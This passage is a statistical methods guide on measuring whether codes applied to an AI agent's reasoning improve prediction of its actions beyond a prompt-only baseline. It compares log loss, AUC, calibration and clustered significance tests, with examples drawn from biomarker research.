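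Analysts should report tests on both new and known prompts. If a code adds much more on new prompts than on known ones, it probably reflects something in the prompt that the features don't capture. That may still help a monitor, but it doesn't explain why runs on the same prompt differ. A gain on known prompts that disappears on new ones suggests that the code's relationship with the action varies from prompt to prompt.

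A hybrid test is possible when the analyst can run the new prompts a few times. The analyst fits weights for the codes and for the prompt's action rate on the training prompts, then estimates each test prompt's action rate from a separate set of that prompt's rollouts. This tests whether the codes' weights carry over to prompts that weren't used to fit them, although the baseline does use some data from those prompts.

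Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, show that a predictor can do much worse on new tests than on new agent configurations. They recorded 1,949 runs of AI agents that operate microscopes, covering 105 agent configurations and 53 tests. A random forest predicted whether new configurations would pass known tests with an AUC of 0.78, and its strongest feature was the identity of the test. That feature is useless for entirely new tests, so Johnson and Abshire removed it when predicting those results, and the AUC was 0.55. The agent's settings alone were of little use in predicting which runs would succeed on an unfamiliar task.

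Ge and colleagues compare more kinds of split. They start from item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the log-odds of success are the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. This difficulty can be estimated from other agents' results, but a new task has none, so they predict its difficulty from its features. The table gives their AUCs for SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

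| What they hold out | What the test estimates | AUC of the comparison model | AUC of their model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual responses | Predictions for known agents on known tasks | 0.875 | 0.870 |
| Whole tasks | Predictions for new tasks from the same benchmark | 0.656 | 0.763 |
| The whole benchmark | Predictions for tasks from an unfamiliar benchmark | 0.571 | 0.696 |

The baseline depends on how the data are split. When individual responses are held out, it is standard item response theory, which already has a difficulty for every task. When tasks are held out, it is the agent's average success rate, and when a whole benchmark is held out, it is the average success rate of the agent's language model. The paper's model has a lower AUC on new tasks (0.763) than on known ones (0.870), but it improves on the baseline for new tasks and is slightly worse than the baseline for known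 ones.

The prediction methods also differ between the 0.870 and 0.696 results, and 0.696 is the best of three versions on the test benchmark, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the split alone. The first row is also only roughly equivalent to the known-prompt test, because the method predicts a known agent's result on a task that other agents have tried, not another rollout by the same agent.

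Ge and colleagues' task features contain more than the prompt, since they include the reference solution and the tests that grade the agent's work. When they used only the problem statement, the AUC on new SWE-bench Pro tasks was 0.718 or 0.726, depending on the type of feature.

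## Comparing the models on log loss and AUC

After choosing the baseline and the folds, the analyst fits two models to the same training rollouts and scores both on the same held-out ones. Let *r* be the baseline's forecast for a prompt, which can be its measured action rate or a prediction from its features. The same forecast in log-odds is *s* = ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). The nested models are

smaller: log-odds of the action = *a* + *bs*

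larger: log-odds of the action = *a* + *bs* + *c*₁*k*₁ + … + *c*ₘ*k*ₘ,

where the *k*s are the codes. Each model has its own estimates of *a* and *b*.

In the running example, with true action rates as the baseline and the values code as the only code, the smaller model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The larger model has *a* = −1.386, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2.773. A prompt with no deadline has *s* = −2.197, so the smaller model always forecasts 10%. The larger model forecasts 30.8% if the code is present (log-odds of −2.197 − 1.386 + 2.773 = −0.810) and 2.7% if it is absent.

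If coders grade how strongly the reasoning expresses a value, the model should use the grades as they are. *Statistically Efficient Ways to Quantify Added Predictive Value of New Measurements* (2018) lists cutting a continuous measurement into categories as a common mistake because it makes a new measurement look less useful than it is.

### A refitted baseline or a fixed offset

The analyst can also fix *b* at 1 in both models, which makes *s* an *offset*, a term whose weight the model can't change. *Testing the additional predictive value of high-dimensional molecular data* (Boulesteix and Hothorn, 2010) uses an offset to test whether gene activity adds to clinical predictors such as age and tumour stage. If a published risk score exists, its log-odds become the offset. Otherwise, Boulesteix and Hothorn fit a logistic regression to the clinical predictors and keep its weights fixed while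 they add the genes. They argue that this focuses more clearly on the added value than letting the clinical weights change.

A fixed offset works badly if the baseline's probabilities are wrong. For example, the earlier baseline forecasts 30%, 50% and 70% when the correct probabilities are 10%, 50% and 90%. Refitting gives *b* = 2.59 and restores the correct probabilities. The table shows the apparent gains in nats with and without refitting.

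| How the forecasts enter the models | Gain from the values code | Gain from the urgency code |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted in both | 0.113 | 0 |
| Fixed in both | 0.136 | 0.027 |
| Fixed in the smaller, refitted in the larger | 0.190 | 0.078 |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Anyone who compares a raw forecast with a fitted model that includes it will attribute to the codes any improvement that comes from correcting the forecast.

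An offset can also hide part of the code's gain, even if the baseline is perfect. Suppose another experiment has two equally common kinds of prompt, and a code appears in 10% of rollouts on one kind and 90% on the other. On both kinds, the agent takes the action in 90% of the rollouts with the code and 10% of those without it. The action rates are then 18% and 82%, but the prompt gives no further information once the code is known, so the larger model should set *b* to zero. Adding the code improves log loss by 0.146 nats with refitting, but by only 0.087 with a fixed offset.

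Refitting is the better default. A fixed offset is right for measuring what codes add to an existing score that will stay in use unchanged. It also makes sense when there are too few training prompts to estimate *b* well, the forecasts are already well calibrated, and the code is about equally informative on every prompt, as the values code is.

### Penalties, interactions and calibration

The models may not need a penalty on large weights with two codes and thousands of rollouts, but they probably need one with forty codes. The penalty should apply to the codes but not to the baseline. If it held the baseline's weight *b* at 0.39 in both models, correct forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would become 30%, 50% and 70%, and the urgency code would again seem to add 0.027 nats.

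Medical researchers often protect their baselines this way. *Large-scale benchmark study of survival prediction methods using multi-omics data* (2020) includes a method that leaves the clinical variables unpenalized and uses their prediction as an offset for the molecular ones. To save computing time, the study calculated the offsets on the same data used to fit them, although earlier work had found that cross-validated offsets gave slightly better predictions. *Priority-Lasso* also reports better accuracy with cross-validated offsets on leukemia data, though these models took longer to compute and selected more variables.

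The larger model above gives a code the same weight on every prompt. To let the weight vary with a prompt feature *x*, the analyst adds an interaction:

log-odds of the action = *a* + *bs* + *gx* + *ck* + *dkx*.

Without *dkx*, a logistic regression can't use the earlier code for mentions of the manager, because that code has opposite meanings on the two halves of the prompts. The smaller model also needs *gx*, or the comparison will attribute to the codes what *x* contributes alone. For a test on new prompts, *x* has to be something known about them, such as the deadline, not the prompt identifier.

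Interactions usually matter less than this. *Statistically Efficient Ways to Quantify Added Predictive Value of New Measurements* adds cholesterol to age and sex to predict coronary artery disease in 2,258 patients, and finds that high cholesterol predicts disease more strongly in younger patients. The likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the number of patients times the improvement in log loss on the fitted data, rises by 107.5 when cholesterol and its interaction are added. The interaction accounts for 11.2 of this, about a tenth. An analyst with twenty codes and several prompt features could add a hundred interactions and overfit, so it is safer to choose a few using the development prompts.

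A model is calibrated if the action happens in about 30% of the rollouts where it forecasts 30%, and likewise for other forecasts. To check this, the analyst regresses the held-out actions on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. Suppose the larger model overfits and doubles the effect of the values code, shifting the log-odds by 2.773 in either direction instead of 1.386. The gain in log loss then falls from 0.113 nats to 0.027. The analyst can correct this by using a stronger penalty, or by fitting a correction to cross-validated predictions within the training data and applying it to both models.

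### The gain in log loss

The gain is the held-out log loss of the smaller model minus that of the larger. For *N* rollouts, it equals

gain = (1/*N*) Σ ln(*q*ᵢ,large / *q*ᵢ,small),

where *q*ᵢ is the probability that a model gave to what happened in rollout *i*. Both models have to predict the same rollouts. If the analyst scored the larger model only on rollouts with clear reasoning, and these came mostly from prompts with rates near 0 or 1, its log loss would be lower even if the codes were useless.

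The table shows how the values code improves prediction on prompts with no deadline, where the agent sends the file in 10% of rollouts.

| Code | What the agent does | Rollouts per 100 | Probability given to it, smaller → larger | Gain per rollout (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Sends the file | 8 | 10% → 30.8% | 1.124 |
| Present | Does not send it | 18 | 90% → 69.2% | −0.262 |
| Absent | Sends the file | 2 | 10% → 2.7% | −1.308 |
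| Absent | Does not send it | 72 | 90% → 97.3% | 0.078 |

The code makes the forecast worse in 20 of the 100 rollouts, but the total gain over all 100 is 7.3 nats, an average of 0.073 per rollout.

If both models are ideal, each one's expected log loss is the entropy that remains given its predictors, so the expected gain is the conditional mutual information:

H(*A* | *P*) − H(*A* | *P*, *C*) = I(*A*; *C* | *P*).

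Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, prove this for any feature added to a set of known ones. They use it to decide which measurement to take next, for example which medical test to order for a patient. They also work out what happens when the models are imperfect:

expected gain = I(*A*; *C* | *P*) + *D*small − *D*large,

where each *D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The error can go in either direction. The overconfident model above has *D*large = 0.086 and *D*small = 0, so its gain is 0.113 − 0.086 = 0.027. When only the larger model corrects the forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70%, *D*small is 0.078 and *D*large is 0, which is why the urgency code seems to gain 0.078.

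Once the baseline is accurate, the measured gain will usually fall below the conditional mutual information, because the larger model has more weights to estimate. Each extra weight adds roughly 1/(2*N*) nats to the held-out loss, where *N* is now the number of training rollouts. With 4,000 training rollouts, twenty useless codes would give a gain of about −0.0025 nats. The added loss is larger if rollouts on the same prompt resemble each other in ways that the baseline does not capture.

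*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* uses a simulation with 15 markers to show how limited training data affects AUC. It trains logistic regressions on 60 to 480 cases and compares their AUC with the best possible for such a model. On average, the AUC is too high on the training data and too low on new data.

A model can also fall short because it has the wrong form, for example if it lacks an interaction. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines *V-information*, the reduction in log loss that the best model within a chosen family can achieve. The family might be all logistic regressions without interactions. Within this family, the manager code has zero V-information given the action rate, although its conditional mutual information given the full prompt is 0.693 nats. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*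 (2023) notes that V-information is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information, but gets closer to it as the predictors improve. Reports should therefore state which type of model produced each gain.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extend V-information to comparisons with a baseline in *Conditional probing*. They study how well a simple classifier can predict properties such as a word's part of speech from a language model's internal layers. The usual method gives one classifier only the baseline and another only the layer, then subtracts the first classifier's performance from the second's. They instead compare a classifier given only the baseline with one given both the baseline and the layer.

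In their results, the usual method showed the second of two layers in the language model ELMo having 0.04 bits less information about part of speech than the first (0.16 against 0.20). With the baseline in both classifiers, the difference was 0.02 bits (0.20 against 0.22). In the running example, the usual method would give the wrong sign, because the values code alone has a log loss of 0.500 nats, which is worse than the 0.448 of the action rates alone. Adding the code to those rates lowers the log loss by 0.113 nats.

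### Results for the two codes

The table gives the best possible results in the running example. Within-prompt AUC compares only rollouts on the same prompt.

| Predictors | Log loss | AUC | Within-prompt AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Overall rate and urgency code | 0.599 | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.713 |
| Overall rate and values code | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
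| Per-prompt rates | 0.448 | 0.856 | 0.500 | 0.767 |
| Per-prompt rates and urgency code | 0.448 | 0.856 | 0.500 | 0.767 |
| Per-prompt rates and values code | 0.335 | 0.925 | 0.800 | 0.867 |

Adding the values code to per-prompt rates reduces log loss by 25%, while adding the urgency code improves none of the four measures.

The average hides large differences between prompts.

| Action rate of the prompt | Gain from the values code | Share of the prompt's log loss | Gain in accuracy |
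|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.073 | 22% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.193 | 28% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.073 | 22% | 0 |

The gains are fairly similar as a share of the uncertainty each prompt leaves. Accuracy reflects none of the gains at 10% and 90%, because the code never changes the predicted label there.

Accuracy has another problem if the recorded action has more than two outcomes. Suppose an agent sends the file in 40% of rollouts, refuses in 30% and asks a question in 30%, and a code reveals only whether it will send the file. The code raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.70. If the analyst merges refusing and asking into "does not send", the same code raises accuracy from 0.60 to 1.00, a larger gain from less detailed data. The code reduces log loss by 0.673 nats in both cases. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) proves that, apart from changes of scale, log loss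 gives the only measure of predictive benefit for which processing the outcome in this way never makes the extra information look more useful.

### Why AUC and log loss can disagree

AUC uses only the order of the forecasts, so a badly calibrated model can still score well. The overconfident model that kept only 0.027 of the 0.113 nats still has an AUC of 0.914, up from 0.856 for the action rates alone. Someone who looked only at AUC would think the model had learned most of what it could from the code. Cook considers both calibration and ranking essential when comparing two prediction models. A monitor that alerts a person whenever the forecast exceeds 20% depends on the probabilities as well as their order.

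The pooled AUC also combines two kinds of rollout pairs. The baseline performs at chance on pairs from prompts with the same action rate, but it already ranks most pairs from prompts with different rates correctly.

| Pairs of one rollout with the action and one without | Share of pairs | AUC, rates only | AUC, rates and values code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of prompt | 19% | 0.500 | 0.800 |
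| Different kinds of prompt | 81% | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.856 | 0.925 |

The large improvement among prompts of the same kind makes up only a fifth of the pooled figure. That share may be far smaller in real data, because most prompts will have their own action rate. With 60 prompts, 20 of each kind, and 100 rollouts per prompt, only about 1% of the pairs come from the same prompt.

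The change in AUC is even smaller when the baseline is strong. If half the prompts have an action rate of 1% and the other half 99%, the rates alone give an AUC of 0.990, and adding the values code raises it to 0.996. Log loss is also already low, so it cannot fall far, but its drop from 0.056 to 0.048 nats is a 15% reduction.

*Signed Total Hip–Femoral Neck T-Score Discordance and Prevalent Proximal Femur Fracture*, a study of elderly patients, is a medical example. The baseline model used a bone density score and 12 other variables, and the new marker was the difference between two bone density scores. Adding the marker clearly improved the likelihood (p < 0.001), but the AUC rose by only 0.005 or 0.009, depending on how the model used the marker. A clearly detectable gain can still be small, so this result doesn't show that AUC is wrong.

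Percentage improvements also depend heavily on the scale. In an example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, adding one new marker raised the AUC from 0.822 to 0.841, an increase of 2.3%. It raised a rescaled Brier score, which is based on the squared errors of the forecasts, from 0.306 to 0.344, an increase of 12.4%. The percentages differ partly because a useless model has an AUC of 0.5 but a rescaled Brier score of 0.

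*Statistically Efficient Ways to Quantify Added Predictive Value of New Measurements* recommends comparing models by their likelihood, and argues that AUC gives too little credit for extreme forecasts that turn out to be right. In its example, adding cholesterol raised the AUC from 0.770 to 0.795 and accounted for 18% of the combined model's total improvement in likelihood. By the same calculation, the values code accounts for 31% of the full model's improvement in log loss over predicting the overall rate (0.113 of 0.358 nats), but only 16% of the rise in AUC from 0.5 to 0.925.

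### AUC within prompts

Within-prompt AUC avoids the mixture. The analyst calculates an AUC from the rollouts of each prompt and then averages over prompts. Any prompt-only predictor scores 0.5, however good it is. For a single binary code that makes the action more likely, the formula is

within-prompt AUC = 1/2 + (share with the code when the action happens − share with the code when it does not)/2.

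For the values code, this is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80 on every prompt. For the urgency code, it is 0.5.

This measure is undefined for prompts whose rollouts all end the same way. With ten rollouts per prompt and a 10% action rate, the analyst would lose about 35% of the prompts, and the rest would tend to have more actions. The weighting of prompts also matters if a code works better on some prompts than others. With 100 rollouts each, a prompt with a 50% action rate has 2,500 pairs to compare and one with a 10% rate has 900, so counting all pairs equally gives more weight to prompts with intermediate rates than counting all prompts equally does.

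A code can have a high within-prompt AUC but improve forecasts only slightly. The values code still has an AUC of 0.80 on prompts with a 1% action rate, but it lowers the log loss there by only 0.008 nats.

### How much accuracy the information allows

The running example shows how loose Anwar and colleagues' bound on the uplift can be. The uplift is the accuracy that an ideal reader of the prompt gains from also seeing the reasoning. If the values code captures everything the reasoning reveals about the action, the uplift is 0.867 − 0.767 = 0.10, while the bound allows anything from 0 to √(2 × 0.113) = 0.475.

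The proof of the upper limit uses three inequalities, and following the example through them shows where the gap comes from.

| Step | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Uplift in accuracy | 0.100 |
| 1 | Average total change in the outcome probabilities | 0.344 |
| 2 | Average of √(2 × divergence), by Pinsker's inequality | 0.447 |
| 3 | √(2 × average divergence), by Jensen's inequality | 0.475 |

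Most of the gap arises at step 1. On a prompt with a 50% rate, the code changes the probabilities of sending and not sending the file by 0.3 each, or 0.6 in total, but accuracy rises by only 0.3. On the other prompts, the probabilities change by 0.216 in total and accuracy doesn't rise.

The bound is therefore a poor estimate of the uplift, although it can rule out a large one if the conditional mutual information is tiny. It rules out an uplift of more than 2 percentage points only if the conditional mutual information is at most 0.0002 nats. A measured gain that small doesn't show that this condition holds, because fitted models can miss information that an ideal reader would use.

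### What to report

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Log loss of the overall rate, the smaller model and the larger model | To see how good the baseline is and how much uncertainty it leaves |
| Gain in nats, and as a share of the smaller model's log loss | To compare codes within an experiment and, more cautiously, between experiments |
| Gain by action rate of the prompt | To tell weak codes from prompts that leave little to predict |
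| Pooled AUC of both models | To see how well each model ranks rollouts across all prompts |
| Within-prompt AUC, with its weighting and the number of prompts left out | To see whether the codes separate rollouts on the same prompt |
| Accuracy or another decision measure, with its threshold | To judge the effect on a specific use, such as alerts from a monitor |
| Calibration slope of both models | To check whether poor probabilities are hiding or inflating the gain |
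| Type of model, penalties, interactions, and whether the baseline is refitted or fixed | To know which models the gain applies to |
| Number of prompts and rollouts, with confirmation that both models predicted the same ones | To check that the comparison is fair |

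## Testing whether the improvement is real

The gains in the running example are exact because they are calculated from its true probabilities. In a real experiment, those probabilities are unknown, and a useless code may seem to help by chance in a limited sample. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large as the one observed. The *size* of a test is how often it reports an effect when none exists, which should be 5% at the usual threshold. Its *power* is how often it detects an effect that does exist.

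### Likelihood-ratio tests and AUC tests

Medical researchers often test a new marker in two ways. One is to test its weight in the regression, using either the likelihood-ratio test, which compares the likelihood-ratio statistic with a chi-square distribution, or the Wald test, which divides the estimated weight by its standard error. The other is to compare the AUCs of the models with and without the marker using the DeLong test, which divides the difference by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

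The two approaches often give different results. Vickers and colleagues cite a study of whether body mass index helps predict high-grade prostate cancer. The regression test gave p = 0.001, but the test of the rise in AUC from 0.718 to 0.725 gave p = 0.6.

To compare the three tests, they simulated an established marker and a new one in 500 patients, half of whom had the disease. They fitted logistic regressions with and without the new marker, applied all three to the same data, and repeated this 2,000 times for each setting. The table shows how often each test found an effect.

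| Setting | Likelihood ratio | Wald | DeLong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New marker useless (range over 16 settings) | 4.3–5.9% | 4.3–5.7% | 0–0.6% |
| New marker useful, established marker useless | 90.8% | 90.8% | 58.1% |
| Both markers useful | 90.5% | 90.3% | 35.9% |

The DeLong test almost never gave a false positive, but it missed many real effects, and it missed more as the baseline improved. This is a serious problem for testing coded reasoning, because a fair comparison needs a strong prompt-only baseline.

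*Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg, 2011) explains why. The DeLong test assumes that a useless marker lowers the AUC half the time. But in a regression, the sign of the marker's weight is fitted to the data, so the AUC usually rises on that data even if the marker is noise. The test also assumes that different patients' scores are independent, although they all depend on the same estimated weights. In one simulation with a useless marker, the test statistic had a mean of 0.353 and a variance of 0.232, instead of the 0 and 1 that the test assumes. It would have to be 3.3 of its own standard deviations above its mean to reach the usual threshold of 1.96.

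The distribution also has the wrong shape. *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D’Agostino, 2012) shows that it isn't normal when the new predictor is useless. *Nonparametric Estimation of the AUC of an Index with Estimated Parameters* (Doyle-Connolly and Michael) explains that in that case the two models' scores converge as the sample grows, so the main random terms in their AUCs cancel and leave only a much smaller remainder.

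A 2013 reply to Vickers and colleagues, *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, attributes their results to how they used the DeLong test. The test compares two fixed models on new data, but Vickers and colleagues refitted the models in every simulation and tested them on the training data. In the reply's 20,000 simulations, which kept two equally good models fixed and drew only new test scores, the DeLong test's false positive rate was close to 5%. The likelihood-ratio and Wald tests gave too many false positives in small samples.

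Much of the disagreement comes from testing different hypotheses. The regression tests check whether the marker would help a model with unlimited training data, while the DeLong test on new data checks whether two particular fitted models rank cases equally well. *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance* (Pepe, Kerr and colleagues, 2012) proves that, for ideal models, the AUC is unchanged exactly when the marker adds no information. If the AUCs are equal, the two sets of predicted probabilities must have the same distribution, and so the same variance. The difference between those variances equals the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. That average must therefore be zero, so the marker can't have changed any case's predicted probability.

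Pepe and colleagues therefore recommend testing the marker's weight once and then estimating the size of the improvement. Vickers and colleagues also recommend a single test. According to the reply, two tests are useful in early research because a disagreement between them may reveal a mistake. For codes, it seems best to choose one test of association in advance and report the held-out gain separately.

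### Why a useless code lowers held-out performance

Testing on new data doesn't fully solve the problem. When Seshan and colleagues fitted the models on one sample and applied the DeLong test to another, useless markers gave false positive rates of 2% to 9% if the established marker was useful. They still consider the test invalid, although these rates are not far from 5%. A useless marker gets a small random weight, which adds noise to the scores and lowers the AUC on new data, so the two fitted models perform differently even though the marker contains no information.

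Log loss has the same problem, as in the earlier example where twenty useless codes gave a slightly negative gain. A gain of zero can therefore be evidence that the codes contain information. In leave-one-out cross-validation on independent rows without a penalty, a gain of zero corresponds to a likelihood-ratio statistic of about twice the number of codes, which is 2 for one code (p = 0.16) and 40 for twenty codes (p = 0.005). It would be wrong to conclude from a zero gain that none of the twenty codes is related to the action, even though adding them doesn't improve prediction.

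Economists have the same difficulty when they compare nested forecasting models, and the *Clark–West adjustment* corrects for it when the measure is squared error. For an action *A*, recorded as 0 or 1, and forecasts *q*small and *q*large, the adjusted gain is the average of

(*A* − *q*small)² − [(*A* − *q*large)² − (*q*large − *q*small)²].

Suppose the smaller model correctly forecasts 10%, and a useless code makes the larger model forecast 12% in half of the rollouts and 8% in the other half. The average squared error rises from 0.0900 to 0.0904, but the last term adds back 0.0004, so the adjusted gain is zero. The same holds in general because the adjusted gain simplifies to 2(*A* − *q*small)(*q*large − *q*small). If the smaller model is right, its errors average zero whatever the larger model forecasts, so the product also averages zero. A clearly positive average suggests that the code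 carries information, even if the larger model has a higher squared error.

The adjustment doesn't carry over exactly to log loss. *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) gives a related likelihood-based test that keeps the correct size in large samples whether or not the models are nested. For codes, shuffling within prompts (described below) is simpler, because it measures how much useless codes raise the loss in the same data.

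### What repeated rollouts change

Ordinary versions of these tests assume independent rows. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) notes that even the standard test of whether an AUC differs from 0.5 makes this assumption. Rollouts on the same prompt share an action rate, so their rows are correlated.

The *intraclass correlation* measures this resemblance. For a binary action, it is the variance of the prompts' action rates divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the overall rate. In the running example, this is 0.107/0.25 = 0.43. With *J* prompts, *n* rollouts of each and an intraclass correlation of *ρ*, the data contain as much information about the overall rate as

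*Jn* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent rollouts. For 40 prompts with 25 rollouts each, that is 1,000/11.2, or about 89.

Ignoring the clustering of rollouts by prompt can produce many false positives. Suppose half of the 40 prompts happen to mention a hospital, which has nothing to do with the action, and a code records the mention in every rollout on those prompts. With a baseline that uses only the overall action rate, this code would be significant about 56% of the time in an ordinary likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level. A code assigned to each rollout by coin flip would be significant only about 5% of the time, because it doesn't cluster by prompt.

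The problem disappears if the baseline contains each prompt's true action rate, since rollouts on a prompt are independent once its rate is known. Real baselines leave some of the resemblance between rollouts on the same prompt unexplained, so analysts who rely on prompt features should at least calculate standard errors from differences between whole prompts, which most statistical software can do.

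The gain from a code usually clusters much less than the action does. In the running example, the values code's gain per rollout has an intraclass correlation of 0.016, so the 1,000 rollouts estimate the average gain about as precisely as 726 independent ones would.

### Resampling whole prompts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. To respect the clustering, it has to draw prompts.

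1. For every held-out rollout, save the predictions of both models and the difference in log loss.
2. Draw 40 prompts at random from the 40 in the data, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Include all 25 rollouts each time a prompt is drawn, and calculate the average gain and the change in AUC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval.

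For the values code, the interval would typically run from about 0.080 to 0.146 nats around the gain of 0.113. Drawing single rollouts instead would give about 0.085 to 0.141, which is too narrow. The difference would be larger if the code worked well on some prompts and badly on others. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) draws single test cases and uses the same draw for both models. Sharing the draw is right for rollouts too, but drawing them singly is appropriate only if they are independent. If several prompts are versions of one scenario, the analyst should draw whole scenarios. With only about ten prompts, even the correct bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

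This procedure tests whether the two fitted models would perform differently on new prompts of the same kind. It is a poor test of whether a code carries any information, because a useless code has a slightly negative expected gain. Refitting the models in each bootstrap sample may not help. Pepe and colleagues tried this for the change in AUC on the training data, and the test was still too conservative.

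Demler and colleagues suggest giving a confidence interval for the change in AUC only after a significant test of association. For codes, the interval is worth reporting either way, because a non-significant result could mean that the gain is tiny or that the experiment was too small to tell. However, Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2017) found in *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve* that the usual interval was inaccurate for small gains, and that calculating it on the square root of the gain worked better.

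### Shuffling codes within a prompt

A permutation test breaks the link between codes and actions on purpose and checks how large a gain remains.

1. Calculate the held-out gain with the real codes.
2. Within each prompt, randomly reassign the codes among its rollouts. Move all of a rollout's codes together, and leave the actions in place.
3. Refit the larger model in every fold and calculate the gain again. The smaller model doesn't use the codes, so it stays the same.
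4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled gains at least as large as the real one, divided by 1,000.

The null hypothesis is that codes and actions are unrelated among rollouts on the same prompt. Shuffling within each prompt preserves its action rate and code frequencies, so codes that only identify the prompt don't raise the real gain above the shuffled gains. The shuffled gains also include the loss in predictive performance from fitting useless codes. If they average −0.0025 nats, the test compares the real gain with −0.0025, not zero.

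Shuffling a code across all rows tests something different from shuffling it within prompts. For example, the agent sends the file 43 percentage points more often in rollouts with the urgency code than in those without it. Shuffling this code across all 1,000 rows gives differences around zero, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the real difference looks very large. Shuffling it within prompts gives differences around 43 points, so the real difference looks ordinary. Shuffling across all rows also breaks the link between the code and the deadline, so a significant result could reflect only that link.

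The test requires a prompt's rollouts to be interchangeable apart from their codes and actions. If half of them used a different temperature or model version, the analyst should shuffle separately within each half.

Testing whether one code improves prediction beyond the others is harder, because shuffling it alone also breaks its links with the other codes. A method by Seshan and colleagues could be adapted. They use linear regression to predict a new marker (here, the code being tested) from the existing ones, then shuffle only the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. In their simulations, a test of the AUC difference using this method had false positive rates of 4% to 6% and nearly the same power as the Wald test. For rollouts, the regression would also need an indicator for each prompt, and the errors would have to be shuffled within prompts. Seshan and colleagues tested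 the method only on normally distributed markers, so its accuracy with binary codes needs checking.

### Removing the prompt's own rate

*Conditional logistic regression* uses the earlier model with a separate weight *a*ⱼ for each prompt and a weight *c* for the code, but does not estimate *a*ⱼ. It takes the number of actions on each prompt as given and uses only the information about which rollouts they occurred in.

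Suppose a prompt has two rollouts, one with the code and one without, and exactly one of them ends in the action. The probability that it is the one with the code is

e^(*a*ⱼ + *c*) / (e^(*a*ⱼ + *c*) + e^(*a*ⱼ)) = e^*c* / (e^*c* + 1).

The prompt's weight cancels, so it doesn't matter whether the action is common or rare on that prompt. For the values code, *c* is 2.773 and the probability is 16/17, or 94%. For the urgency code, *c* is 0 and the probability is 50%.

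The test is whether *c* is zero. With a single binary code, this test is almost the same as the Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines a two-by-two table from each prompt. Estimating every *a*ⱼ in an ordinary logistic regression exaggerates *c* when prompts have few rollouts. With two rollouts per prompt, the estimate approaches twice the true value as the number of prompts grows.

Prompts whose rollouts all end the same way, or all have the same code, contribute nothing to the test. The method also assumes that a code has the same weight on every prompt, so it would miss the effect of the code for mentions of the manager, described earlier, unless the analyst added an interaction. It doesn't estimate the prompts' action rates, so it can't produce forecasts or measure a gain in log loss.

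| Procedure | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap over prompts | The two fitted models have the same expected log loss on new prompts |
| Shuffling within prompts | Codes and actions are unrelated among rollouts on the same prompt |
| Conditional logistic regression | The code's weight is zero after removing each prompt's own rate |
| Shuffling across all rows | The codes are unrelated to the prompt and the action taken together |

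### Dependence between folds

Cross-validation creates another kind of dependence, because the models in different folds share most of their training data. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 studies that tested differences between models using results from cross-validation folds, and found that 204 used a test that treated those results as independent.

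Zeng and colleagues simulated pairs of models with equal expected performance in 420 scenarios. With ten-fold cross-validation, common tests such as the paired t-test gave false positives about 19% of the time. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised this to 77%, because each repetition was treated as new evidence. The DeLong test on the pooled predictions had similar rates, 21% and 77%, on the data set where they tried it.

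The *corrected resampled t-test* allows for the overlap by increasing the standard error. With five folds, it divides the average gain by

√(*s*² · (1/5 + 1/4)),

where *s*² is the variance of the five gains and 1/4 is the ratio of test data to training data. This makes the standard error 1.5 times as large as in an ordinary t-test. The correction assumes a fixed correlation between folds. In one set of simulations, false positives were clearly above 5% in 19% of the scenarios with five folds and 44% of those with ten, although a second set showed no such problem.

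Zeng and colleagues prefer their own SHARP test, which repeatedly splits the data into two halves and runs a separate cross-validation in each. The halves share no data, so the test can estimate the variance and correlation instead of assuming them. But 50 prompts would leave only 25 in each half, and Zeng and colleagues recommend the corrected t-test as a reasonable alternative for small samples.

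The prompt bootstrap described above also leaves out variation from training, because it resamples saved predictions without refitting the models. This probably matters little with two codes and thousands of rollouts, but more with forty codes. Shuffling within prompts is less vulnerable because every shuffle repeats the cross-validation on the same folds, which reproduces the overlap between training sets.

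### Testing many codes

If twenty useless codes are tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of codes, so each code would need p < 0.0025. This is stricter than necessary when codes overlap, such as "mentions the rule" and "respects the rule".

Shuffling can account for the overlap. In each shuffle, the analyst calculates a test statistic for every code, such as the absolute value of its conditional logistic z-score, and records only the largest. A code is significant if its real statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima. The analyst can first run a single test of the combined gain from all the codes, which may detect several weak codes that would each fail on their own.

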